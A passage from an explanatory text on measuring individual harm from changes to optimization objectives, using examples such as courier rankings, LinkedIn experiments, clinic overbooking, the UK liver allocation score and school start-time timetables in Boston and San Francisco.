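A ledger lists everyone the system affected, with their outcome under the old arrangement, their outcome under the new one, and the difference. Four couriers might appear like this:

| Courier | Weekly pay, old ranking | Weekly pay, new ranking | Extra care costs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €400 | €412 | €0 | +€12 |
| B | €400 | €412 | €35 | −€23 |
| C | €400 | €310 | €0 | −€90 |
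| D | €400 | Left the platform | Unknown | Up to −€400 |

The list should start with everyone who was there before the change, because dropping people who leave would hide any harm severe enough to make them quit. If all 80 carers quit, the average pay of the remaining couriers is €412 and nobody still on the payroll has lost anything.

The operator should also decide in advance what counts as a large loss, such as a fifth of a courier's pay. Pay varies, so some couriers will lose that much in any month. To estimate how many, the operator can compare two months from before the change and count the large losses. If 60 couriers normally lose at least a fifth of their pay and 140 do after the change, normal variation doesn't explain about 80 of the losses, though the operator can't tell from the count which 80.

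Last month's pay only approximates what a courier would have earned this month under the old ranking, because demand and weather also change. For decisions the optimizer makes itself, such as who gets which shift, re-running it with the old objective gives a cleaner comparison. For outcomes that also depend on how people respond, companies usually run an experiment.

### What an A/B test can reveal about harm

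In an A/B test, a company gives one version of a system to randomly chosen users and another version to the rest, then compares the averages. *Fairness Through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a website with ten users who each visit once a day. If a new feature doubles total visits, the average is the same whether everyone's visits double or some people's more than quadruple while others' fall.

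The deeper difficulty is that each person experiences only one version. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) works out what we can still learn from a test about the fraction negatively affected, the share of people whom a change makes worse off.

Take an outcome that is either good or bad, such as whether a courier earns at least €400 in a given week. Let p₀ be the share of people with the good outcome under the old version and p₁ the share under the new one. Some people, a share a, would have the good outcome under both versions. A share h would have it only under the old version, and these are the people the change harms. A share b would have it only under the new version, and the rest would have it under neither. The test measures two sums:

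p₀ = a + h and p₁ = a + b

So h = p₀ − a, but the test does not show a. It only limits a. The share a cannot exceed p₀ or p₁, so h is at least p₀ − min(p₀, p₁), which equals max(0, p₀ − p₁). The four shares add up to 1, so a also cannot be less than p₀ + p₁ − 1, or less than zero. This makes h at most min(p₀, 1 − p₁). Together:

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

If half the couriers reach €400 under each version, the change may have harmed nobody, or it may have harmed 50% of them and helped the other 50%. A larger test would not show which is true, because every harm rate from 0% to 50% fits the data equally well. This simple version of the bounds is older than Kallus's paper. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits it to Gadbury and colleagues (2004).

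The calculation assumes that the version one person gets does not affect anyone else's outcome. Courier rankings break this assumption, because couriers compete for the same slots. If half of a city's couriers get the evening reward, some of their gains come from the other half. A platform can reduce this problem by giving every courier in a city the same version, but then it has far fewer units to compare.

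### How recorded features narrow the range

Kallus's main contribution is to use recorded features, such as past bookings, to tighten the bounds. The method applies the formula separately to people with the same features and then averages the results. Suppose a fifth of couriers had no evening bookings before the test, and that pay now varies from courier to courier:

| Couriers | Share of couriers | Reach €400, old version | Reach €400, new version | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
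|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evening bookings | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Some evening bookings | 80% | 75% | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| All, using the feature | 100% | 68% | 72% | 4% | 20% |
| All, ignoring the feature | 100% | 68% | 72% | 0% | 28% |

Adding the feature to the analysis shows that the new version must have pushed at least 4% of couriers below €400, while the test alone is consistent with no harm.

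The range narrows more when the features predict outcomes better. In one of Kallus's simulations it shrank from 0–50% to exactly 25%, but real features are usually less predictive. Kallus also analysed a French experiment that gave unemployed people standard benefits, public job counselling or private job counselling, and recorded who found work within six months. Switching everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share who find work, but some people who would have found work with private counselling would stay unemployed. Kallus could show this only by using features, which raised the lower bound on the fraction harmed from zero to above zero, even after allowing for sampling error.

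The lower bound comes entirely from feature groups whose average outcome gets worse, and Kallus suggests looking there first for the people harmed. But the data cannot identify them individually. Even a policy that gives each feature group the version that is best for it on average may harm some people in a group, and the lower bound for that policy is always zero. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) develops ways to learn treatment rules that limit the share of people harmed, including when the data only give bounds on that share.

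For outcomes measured on a scale, such as income and waiting time, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) use an older result called Makarov bounds in *Path-specific harm decomposition*. For every pay level, they compare the share of people earning that much or less under the two versions. The largest rise in that share is the lower bound on the fraction harmed, and one minus the largest fall is the upper bound. In the original courier example, the share earning €310 or less rises from 0% to 8%, while the share earning €400 or less falls from 100% to 8%. Both bounds are therefore 8%, the true figure. The bounds are equal only because every courier started on the same pay. With ordinary variation in pay, the range between them is much wider, and Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, believe that for continuous outcomes it usually remains uninformative even with features.

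Yan and colleagues also separate direct harm from harm that passes through an intermediate step. Under a new ranking, a carer might earn more per delivery but get fewer slots, so her total income would show no loss. If the platform later cut the delivery rate, she would lose the higher pay and still have fewer slots. The two kinds of harm don't add up to the total harm, because a gain by one route can offset a harm by the other.

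### LinkedIn's inequality index

The fraction negatively affected counts a loss of €1 the same as a loss of €90. An inequality index takes size into account, and it needs no group labels. Saint-Jacques and colleagues, who worked at LinkedIn, used the Atkinson index, which economists developed to compare income distributions. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, it is

A = 1 − [(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / x̄, for ε ≠ 1

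For ε = 1, the index is one minus the geometric mean divided by the ordinary mean. It equals zero if everyone has the same amount. The parameter ε expresses how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. LinkedIn proposed setting it by asking people how much of a total they would give up to have the rest shared more equally. With ε = 1, for example, ten visits split 8–2 between two users have an index of 0.2, so they are worth as much as eight visits split equally. If an experiment raises the index by 0.01, someone with that ε would give up 1% of all visits to avoid the increase.

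LinkedIn computed the index for all of the thousands of experiments it ran over more than a year. Each month a team picked out the experiments with the largest effects in either direction and met the people responsible, who often had not intended the effect. Changes meant to be neutral were often not neutral for everyone. Promoting one feature did not hurt the rest of the site on average, but it made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled the promotion.

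Other changes reduced inequality. With instant job notifications, suitable members heard about a vacancy within minutes of its posting. This narrowed the gap in applications between well-connected and poorly connected members, partly because poorly connected members were less likely to hear of jobs through contacts. Improvements to an app for slow internet connections also helped the least active members most. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the size of such effects, because LinkedIn multiplied the published figures for the notifications by a random number to keep them confidential.

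Measuring inequality only among the people in an experiment can also be misleading. If a site offers a feature only to moderately and highly active members and it helps the moderately active, inequality falls within the experiment but may rise across the whole site. LinkedIn therefore also estimated the site-wide effect. A courier platform would have the same problem if it tested its ranking only on people who already worked evenings, because the test would leave out the carers.

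For the thousand couriers, the index rises from 0 to only about 0.003 with ε = 1. Someone with that ε would give up about 0.3% of total pay to remove the new inequality, but the ranking raised total pay by almost 1%, so it counts as an improvement by this measure. ε would have to be about 3 to reverse that conclusion. But once ε reaches 1, a single person with an outcome of zero pushes the index to its maximum, so a platform that recorded departed couriers as earning nothing could not use values of ε that high.

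The index also ignores who holds which position. If 80 couriers on €400 swapped pay with 80 on €310, the index would not change, although 80 people had lost €90 each. A ledger would show those losses and let the operator rank people by their change in pay. In the courier example, the worst-affected tenth lose an average of €69.60 each. Where only an A/B test is available, comparing the lower tails of the two groups at least reveals losses that the index understates. In the same example, median pay rises by €12 while pay at the fifth percentile falls by €90.

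### Alerts for questions nobody had asked

LinkedIn later added alerts about inequality between groups. Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Representation-Aware Experimentation*, describe a statistic that measures how unequal average outcomes are across chosen groups, such as men and women. It is 0 when the averages match and 1 when only one group has a nonzero average. The system sent an alert if an experiment changed this statistic by more than chance could plausibly explain, given how many comparisons LinkedIn was making.

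Avoiding false alarms was a priority because staff would stop trusting a system that often raised them. In simulations of 1,000 experiments, none of the system's alerts were false discoveries. A simpler method, which compared the change's effects on the two groups, produced false discoveries 80.9% of the time. The simulated data imitated LinkedIn's, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

These alerts work only for groups that someone has chosen in advance, so LinkedIn also ran an automated search over 15 recorded features. In 2021 it had launched more than 100 experiments to increase the value members got from the site, and kept 2% of members out of all of them for comparison. An alert showed that the experiments together had widened the gap between men and women. The search then traced much of the difference to dormant members, who had rarely visited the site. Dormant women had responded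 worse than dormant men, while active men and women had responded similarly. By January 2022 the difference had faded and was no longer statistically clear.

The search did find something new, since nobody had thought to ask about dormant women. But the initial alert depended on gender, so it might have missed a harm shared equally between men and women, as in the version of the courier example where 8% of each lose money. The outcome, visits, was also LinkedIn's own metric. Friedberg and colleagues treat it as a proxy for value to members, but a woman who visits a networking site less often may have lost nothing.

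### Harm as a separate entry

Richens and colleagues start from a philosophical account on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They compare the action taken, a, with a default action, ā. If the outcome was y, the harm is

h = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))

The sum covers each outcome y* that might have followed the default action, weighted by its probability given what actually happened. U is the affected person's utility. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in average utility. If we measure the couriers' utility in euros, their average benefit is €11.04 and their average harm is €7.20, so the average gain is €3.84, as before.

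Keeping the entries for benefit and harm separate lets a decision-maker give harm an extra weight, λ, and accept a change only if its benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times its harm. The couriers' ranking fails this test if a euro lost counts for more than about €1.53 gained.

This extra weight can reduce harm with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied this weighting to a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted to data from clinical trials. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

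Harm is difficult to measure because it depends on outcomes that nobody observes. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but only the second kills people who would have survived without it, and they make up 10% of all patients. A trial of either treatment would show survival rising from 50% to 80%, and Kallus's bounds would put the harmed fraction between 0% and 20% for both. Telling them apart requires knowing how the treatments work. For a ranking, the equivalent might be knowing that some couriers cannot work evenings, whatever the pay.

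### Which baseline counts

Measuring harm requires a default outcome to compare with the actual one. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she is a friend with no obligation to him, the natural default is that he gets no clubs, so she has not harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that he gets the clubs, so she has harmed him. Whoever applies their definition of harm has to choose the default.

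The choice of baseline can reverse the result for an optimizer. Suppose the platform could have used a weaker evening reward that cost each carer €45 a week and gave everyone else €10. The strong reward raises average pay by €3.84 compared with the old ranking, but lowers it by €1.76 compared with the weaker reward. This is because moving from the weaker reward to the strong one takes another €45 from each carer and gives everyone else only €2 more.

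In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm relative to a default level of utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes their outcome to fall below that level. They regard disagreement about the level as a strength of the definition because it shows what people are arguing about. In one of their examples, an automated system misses a tumour that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with that of a human diagnosis, while the hospital compares it with what was possible under the best overall policy. With a default of €350 a week, a carer who falls to €310 has suffered harm, but a courier who drops from €600 to €500 has not. Richens and colleagues object to such thresholds because stealing half of a lottery winner's prize is harmful even though the winner remains rich.

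Other critics doubt that decisions should depend on such comparisons. *The Application Matters* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a forced game of Russian roulette in which a player may switch from a six-chamber gun to a seven-chamber one, each with a single bullet. Switching lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, switching saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills a player who would otherwise have lived with probability 5/42. Someone who gives a death caused by switching twice the weight of a life saved would keep the six-chamber gun, despite its higher risk. Koch and colleagues reply that such a preference can be reasonable elsewhere, for instance for a doctor who prefers standard care.

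Sawant and Stensrud show that counting the people harmed can also lead in a circle. In their tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half. Yet no treatment does better than weak antibiotics for at least two-thirds. The same thing can happen with three couriers and three rankings:

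| | Courier A | Courier B | Courier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | €440 | €420 | €400 |
| Ranking 2 | €400 | €440 | €420 |
| Ranking 3 | €420 | €400 | €440 |

Moving from ranking 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 back to 1 gives two couriers €20 more each and costs the third €40. If a platform approved every change that helped more people than it harmed, it would cycle through the three rankings forever. Giving losses extra weight stops the cycle, but only by favouring whichever ranking is already in place.

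Sawant and Stensrud prefer what they call interventionist harm, which exists only if average utility falls. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, likewise describe this as a definition that needs only experimental observations. It ranks options consistently and avoids guesses about unseen outcomes. It can also give the carers' loss substantial weight if the chosen utility falls steeply at low incomes. But it counts no change when two people swap places, so it cannot replace a ledger for anyone who wants to find the people who lost.

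Favouring the present arrangement is partly justified when people have organized childcare or loans around it, but it becomes a problem if the baseline keeps moving. A platform that always compares this month with last month will record the carers' €90 loss once, then record no harm the following month, when their pay is steady at €310. If someone then proposes removing the evening reward, the platform will count the removal as a harm to 920 people. Keeping the original ranking as the baseline avoids this.

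## Re-running the optimizer with a different objective

A company can test a new objective without imposing it on anyone by re-running the optimizer on last month's cases. Counterfactual objective analysis then compares each person's result under the old and new objectives. The analyst needs access to the software, or at least to its formula. An AI agent that follows a plain-language instruction may have no written weights to change, so it needs a different kind of test.

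### The procedure on a small example

Suppose a depot has to staff 100 evening shifts a month. It has 15 workers, who each work at most six evenings, and four have asked not to work evenings. An agency fills any evenings that staff don't cover, for an extra €40 each. The depot's planning software minimizes the agency bill plus a penalty for each evening it gives to one of the four. The penalty has always been €50, and a manager proposes cutting it to €30.

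The analyst first holds the cases constant (here the shifts, the staff, their requests and the agency's price) so that the effect of a busy month isn't mistaken for an effect of the new penalty. The analyst then lists everything in the objective that could be different, including weights (the penalty), caps (six evenings per person) and omitted costs, such as childcare or the lack of a late bus home. Finally, the analyst changes one item, solves the problem again, and restores that item before changing the next.

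| Penalty for overriding a request | Evening cap for the other eleven | Evenings worked by the four | Agency evenings | Agency bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | 6 | 0 | 34 | €1,360 |
| €30 | 6 | 24 | 10 | €400 |
| €30 | 8 | 12 | 0 | €0 |
| €50 | 8 | 0 | 12 | €480 |

With the €50 penalty, the software hires an agency worker before it overrides a request. The manager's proposed €30 penalty reverses that order, which saves €960 a month and means the average worker does 1.6 more evenings. The change for each person is more informative than the average, because the four go from no evenings to six each and nothing changes for the other eleven.

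After computing these differences, the analyst looks for what the workers who lost the most have in common. In the depot this is obvious, because all four had made the same request, but finding the common trait in a workforce of thousands may take an automated search.

The last step is to find out how much worse the objective gets if the depot spares them. Restoring the old penalty costs €960 a month. The table's last row shows that the depot can spare the four for only €80 a month more than the manager's plan if the other eleven accept up to eight evenings. Neither change in that row achieves this alone, so an analyst who has tried the items one at a time should also try the promising ones together. The eleven would each take on two more evenings, and one of them may have a constraint that she never mentioned.

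Changing weights can also miss compromises. The software assigns the four all 24 evenings at any penalty below €40 and none at any penalty above €40, so no penalty makes it choose something in between. The analyst can find a compromise by setting a limit instead. If each of the four may work at most three evenings, the agency bill is €880.

Some individual differences are accidental. In the third row, the four share 12 evenings, and the software gives the same score whether each gets three or two get six and the others get none. Many schedulers also search from random starting points, so two runs with an identical objective can treat the same person differently. Running the unchanged objective several times shows how large a difference must be to count as an effect of the new objective.

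### Shadow prices

A shadow price is how much the best achievable score would improve if the operator loosened a constraint slightly. If V(b) is the lowest value the objective can reach when some limit is set at b, the shadow price is

λ = −dV/db

Solvers report this number automatically for linear problems in which quantities can take any value. Rosters consist of whole shifts, so the analyst usually has to solve the problem again with the limit one unit looser and calculate V(b) − V(b + 1).

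Under the manager's plan, letting one of the eleven work a seventh evening replaces an agency shift, so the shadow price of that person's cap is €40. The price stays at €40 for the first ten extra evenings. After that, no agency shifts remain, so each further evening replaces an overridden request, which is worth €30. After another 24 evenings, the four have none left to hand over, and the price is zero. A shadow price is therefore reliable only for small changes.

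Limits that protect people also have shadow prices. Suppose the depot bans evening work for the four. Allowing one such evening would save €40 in agency costs and add a €30 penalty, so the score would improve by only €10. Without the ban, the software would disrupt four people's evenings, 24 in total, to improve the score by €240 a month.

A low shadow price on a protective limit is a useful warning that the optimizer is imposing a large change for a small gain in the objective. A high shadow price indicates a real conflict that someone has to decide. Neither measures how much the four lose, because shadow prices are in the objective's units.

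### Overbooked clinic appointments

Clinics lose time when patients don't turn up, so some book two patients into one slot. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) examines scheduling software that predicts which patients are likely to miss an appointment and puts them in overbooked slots or the slots right after those. Its objective is to minimize a weighted sum of all patients' waiting time and the provider's idle time and overtime.

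A simplified calculation shows why this lowers the objective. Suppose appointments last 20 minutes and the clinic double-books two patients who each attend with probability 0.6. Both turn up 36% of the time, compared with 81% if each attended with probability 0.9, so double-booking the less reliable pair creates fewer queues. But a patient from that pair who attends has a 60% chance of finding the other one there. If each is equally likely to go first, she waits six minutes on average, while a patient booked alone in the first slot of the day doesn't wait at all. Whoever has the next slot waits 20 minutes each time both double-booked patients attend. The objective counts that wait only if the patient in the next slot turns up, so giving that slot to an unreliable patient also keeps the objective lower.

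Samorani and colleagues studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments. With state-of-the-art scheduling, the Black patients in the data waited about 30% longer than the others. The researchers then compared other objectives on simulated and real data. Their race-aware objective minimizes the waiting time of whichever racial group expects to wait longest, instead of everyone's. It removed the disparity with similar overall efficiency. They also tried methods that do not use race, but none was both fair and efficient.

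So the clinic could have avoided the longer waits without giving up much, but only by using a label. Some groups have no label, such as patients who miss appointments because they depend on two buses or because an employer changes their shifts at short notice. The software would give them longer waits too, but without a column for either circumstance, nobody could write the equivalent of the race-aware objective. A clinic could still list each patient's predicted wait and call the patients with the longest.

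Clinics have reasons to keep using such predictions. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several studies in which overbooking based on predictions outperformed random or uniform overbooking.

### The UK's liver score

Since March 2018, the UK has had a national scheme for offering livers from brain-dead donors, which make up about half of all donor livers. The British Liver Trust explains that the health service considered giving priority to the sickest patients (need), those likely to live longest after a transplant (utility), or those who would gain the most extra life from one (benefit). It chose benefit. For most patients, the Transplant Benefit Score is their predicted survival with a particular liver minus their predicted survival without a transplant. Both predictions cover only the next five years.

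The scheme's developers re-ran the allocation under different objectives before choosing this one. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how they simulated who would have received each liver under three models, using past patient registrations that were not used to build the models. One model predicted survival on the waiting list, another predicted survival after a transplant, and the Transplant Benefit Score combined them. The combined score performed best when they compared deaths on the waiting list and patients' total life years. In the scheme's first two years, waiting-list mortality fell and survival after transplants did not worsen.

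Neither of those totals shows which patients move down the list. Later modelling used records of patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit between 2002 and 2023, together with synthetic data, to compare predictions by age:

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Disease severity (UKELD score) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
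| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the standard blood-test measure, but the older patients' median allocation score was almost twice as high. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer even though they were too well to meet the minimum criteria for a transplant, which require a UKELD score of at least 49. Many younger patients needed a UKELD score above 60 for a likely offer. The researchers also ran the US and Eurotransplant schemes for comparison, and neither scheme favoured one age group over the other.

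Predicted survival with a transplant is close to the five-year ceiling (about 1,826 days) for both groups. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that survival after a transplant therefore hardly affects the ranking. The score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant.

Changing the horizon can change which patient gains more from a transplant. In a hypothetical case, a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without and 15 with. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains two years and the older patient gains four. Over their whole lives, they gain 27 and 14. A ten-year horizon still favours the older patient, by nine years to seven, and the younger patient gains more only when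 the horizon is longer than 17 years. An analyst who tried ten years and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the horizon doesn't matter.

The horizon is only part of the explanation. If the predictions are right, the older patients would die much sooner without a transplant, so a score based on need alone would also put them first. After the scheme began, mortality became more equal across ages. The case for younger patients therefore depends on either counting the decades they could gain or doubting the predictions, which come from limited follow-up and possibly biased waiting-list data. A need score based on UKELD would rank the two groups about equally.

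The predictions did go wrong for another group, patients with liver cancer. For the scheme's first three years, these patients rarely received livers through the score, because it predicted that having cancer lengthened a patient's survival on the waiting list. According to Narayanan and colleagues, this error was hard to see in the model's coefficients because cancer patients had a separate model. Simulating a population of patients exposed the error. Outsiders could run such a simulation without the health service's software because the formula was known. One surgeon built a web app that calculates the score, and a 31-year-old patient used it to discover how much her age counted against her.

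The waiting times are consistent with the modelling. Younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60, according to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, replied that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives.

In October 2022 the agency updated the estimates behind the score, partly to correct how the score treated cancer patients. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, shows less clear benefits than the first two years did. In the periods before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%.

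In April 2025 seven patient organizations asked the agency to look beyond the five-year cap and consider quality of life, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). A review committee then drafted a redesign. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from that September, reports that the draft recommended a need-based score that includes quality of life, an appeals process, and a tool for calculating a patient's priority, and advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. Manas (2025) told transplant staff in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete by December 2025 and about to enter its implementation phase. Moving from benefit to need would change the objective itself, a larger change than lengthening the horizon. It will help younger patients only if the new measure of need does not reproduce the old predictions.

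### Boston's school timetable

An ordinary audit would check race and age. The families who objected to Boston's 2017 timetable were closer to an unlabelled group, because the worst-affected were those whose jobs and childcare could not move with the school day.

Boston's public schools had kept most of their start times since 1990. About 74% of high-school students started before 8:00, although paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers. Elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, and poorer high-school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

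School buses make start times hard to change. A bus can serve up to three schools in a morning if their start times are far enough apart, so moving one school can require another bus elsewhere. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, first wrote a program for the bus routes alone. It allowed the district to take 50 buses off the road and save almost $5 million a year without lengthening the average ride. They then extended it to choose start times. In simplified form, the extended program minimizes

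Σ c(S, t_S) + Σ c(S, t_S, S′, t_S′)

The first sum adds up how undesirable each school S's start time t_S is. The second adds a penalty for each pair of schools, such as the expense when their start times prevent them from sharing buses. Each objective contributes its own penalties to both sums, and officials choose how much weight each objective gets. The program starts from random times, re-optimizes a few schools while holding the rest fixed, and repeats this until it finds no improvement.

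After a public consultation, the district settled on four main objectives. It wanted more high-school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary students to finish after 16:00, priority for schools with many special-education students, and savings on buses to spend in classrooms. It also wanted to achieve these equitably. Bertsimas and colleagues explored tens of thousands of trade-offs between such objectives. The chosen timetable cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 16:00 from 33% to 15%. They estimated that the timetable would make up to $18 million available for classrooms.

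None of the four objectives penalized an early start for young children, and two encouraged it. Moving the high schools later left early bus runs to fill, and an elementary school that must finish before 16:00 has to start earlier. Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All* reports that the plan was to contain bus costs by moving elementary schools and schools that run through eighth grade, many of which had opened after 9:00, into the early slots.

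The School Committee approved the policy unanimously on 6 December 2017, and the district announced the new times the next day. According to a statement on the Boston Teachers Union's website, start times at some schools would shift by as much as two hours, and children as young as four would start as early as 7:15. The change would be an inconvenience for some parents, according to the statement, and "a severe hardship" for others. The statement also said that officials had asked parents about later high-school starts but never about earlier elementary ones.

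The two differ mostly in circumstance. Suppose a school moves its start time from 9:30 to 7:30 and its finish from 15:30 to 13:30. A parent at home all day loses some sleep, but a parent who works until 15:00 and used to collect her child now needs 90 minutes of childcare every school day, or 270 hours over a 180-day school year.

More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and the superintendent withdrew it within two weeks. Bertsimas and colleagues describe the withdrawal as a delay to allow time to adjust the weights and constraints. They argue that their general formulation can model the families' concerns as further objectives. It can do this for early starts with a higher c(S, t_S) for elementary schools before 8:00. But the formula assigns one cost to a whole school at a given time, so it cannot distinguish a school where every family is mildly annoyed from one where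 most are content and 15 parents face losing their jobs.

The district had also surveyed parents and staff about their preferred start times. Most favoured a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within a single school. The program could calculate how many buses each level of satisfaction would require, which gave the district something close to a shadow price for satisfaction. Raising the satisfaction score by one point could require dozens more buses. Thirty buses would cost about $3 million a year, based on the roughly $100,000 a year that Boston had saved per bus.

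That was a discouraging price, but it was for pleasing people in general. Protecting only the families who couldn't adapt might have cost far less, for example through free care before or after school, but the curve didn't show whether it would. Response rates were also lower at schools with more disadvantaged students, so the score gave less weight to families with the least money to pay for care. Similarly, the protest proved that many parents objected, but not that they were the ones with the most to lose.

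### San Francisco's timetable

In December 2020 San Francisco's school district asked Arthur Delarue, who had worked on the Boston plan, for help with its own start times. A California law was about to bar middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools before 8:30. The district's 133 schools had as many as 18 different start times before the pandemic.

In Boston, the optimizer took about 30 minutes to compute a timetable. In San Francisco, Delarue and two colleagues approximated the bus costs more crudely and could produce one in tens of seconds, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches. If each took 30 seconds, officials could look at 120 timetables in an hour instead of two. The researchers narrowed the options to a few thousand that would not ruin the bus budget, then built a tool in an online spreadsheet where officials ticked the constraints they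 wanted and saw the best remaining timetables.

This is close to the procedure in the depot example, with officials choosing which constraint to change next. By April 2021 they had a timetable with three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, that saved nearly $5.5 million a year in transport. It also aligned finishing times at many neighbouring elementary schools so that their teachers could train together, which a bus-routing team would be unlikely to think of.

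*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* reports that the district surveyed about 27,000 parents and staff in 2022. A majority of the elementary-school families and staff who responded approved of the changes, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). This is better evidence than Boston had, because people were judging a timetable they had lived with. But a majority could approve even if the changes severely harmed a few people. If 2% of 27,000 respondents had lost their childcare, for example, that would be 540 people. The survey would also have missed families who had already left the district because of the new times.

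The comparison with Boston can't isolate the effect of the interactive tool either. San Francisco had a legal deadline, and its schools were teaching online when it chose the new times, so fewer families had a daily routine that the change would disrupt. San Francisco still gave early starts to younger children. The new law would soon bar middle and high schools from the 7:50 slot, leaving that slot mainly to elementary schools.

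### When people change their behaviour

The main weakness of re-running an optimizer on past cases is that it assumes people won't change their behaviour. In the example of the thousand couriers, the platform could have replayed a past month's bookings under the new ranking before launching it. The replay would have flagged the 200 couriers with no evening bookings, because none of them would have earned the evening reward. But only 72 of them are carers who cannot switch, and the other 128 would start working evenings once it paid better. The replay would also have missed the remaining eight carers, who had some evening bookings that month, perhaps because a relative was helping.

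If the replay predicts a loss of €90 a week for each of the 200 couriers, it forecasts a total weekly loss of €18,000, but the 80 carers lose €7,200. This error can lead a manager to dismiss the warning. If someone phones 20 of the flagged couriers, about 13 will say they would work evenings, and the caller may conclude that the other seven could do the same.

An analyst can set limits on this error by running the replay under different assumptions about behaviour. The number of couriers who lose ranges from 200 if nobody switches to evening work to zero if everybody with no evening bookings does. Evidence from an earlier change narrows the range. If 60% of daytime couriers took evening work the last time the platform raised evening pay, about 80 of the 200 would probably stay on daytime work, though the replay can't identify which ones.

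Assuming that behaviour stays fixed overstates how widespread the couriers' losses are, but it can also understate harm. Samorani, in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, warns that long waits may discourage patients and lead to more missed appointments. Suppose two patients share a slot, and each one's probability of attending falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The chance that both attend drops from 36% to 25%, so double-booking them looks even more efficient. A replay with the original probabilities would show only the first round of harm.

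The liver score is less exposed to this problem because patients cannot choose their blood results, but doctors can decline an offer. In the scheme's first 90 months, the number of named patients offered a given donor's liver ranged from one to 18, and one patient received 34 offers. A simulation of who gets each liver therefore has to assume which offers doctors will accept, and a new ranking might also change those decisions.

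### Costs that nobody thinks to vary

Boston's researchers compared tens of thousands of trade-offs among four objectives, none of which included early starts for young children. Trying more weights would not have helped, because none of the weights applied to early starts.

Listing each school's change could have revealed it anyway. The old and new start times were both known, so a table sorted by the size of the change would have put the two-hour moves at the top. This is a good reason to compute individual changes in several outcomes, including ones the objective ignores. An average would not have shown the large moves. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), which tests AI agents as go-betweens for officials and an optimizer, uses a ten-school version of San Francisco's problem whose objective includes the average change in start time. Moving one school by 100 minutes gives the same average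 as moving all ten by ten minutes.

The people who can run an optimizer are often not the ones who know which consequences matter. Lian calls this a chicken-and-egg dilemma in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. San Francisco's spreadsheet helped because officials could react to a specific timetable, and it is easier to notice what is wrong with a proposed 7:50 start than to list every possible objection in advance. But the parents who would have to find a sitter were not the ones using the spreadsheet.

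Developers may leave a harm out of the analysis even after someone has pointed it out. In 2015, three years before the liver scheme began, a patient group warned that a five-year cap would underestimate the benefit to younger patients. The developers kept the cap because five years of data were readily available and longer-term data were not. They could still have tested longer periods using rough assumptions about survival, which would at least have shown which patients' positions depended on the length of the cap.

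A harm is harder to find when it doesn't show up in the records. Boston's program had data on students' homes, bus stops and travel times, from which an analyst could calculate when each child would have to leave home, but it had no data on their parents' working hours.

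## Searching records for subgroups that fare worse

In a large workforce, it may be harder to see what the losers have in common than it was at the depot. In subgroup discovery, the analyst gives a program a dataset, a set of possible descriptions, a target variable and a quality function (*Subgroup Discovery in Unstructured Data*, 2022). For the thousand couriers, the target is each person's change in pay. The quality function scores each description, and the program returns the descriptions with the highest scores.

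### Descriptions, quality and beam search

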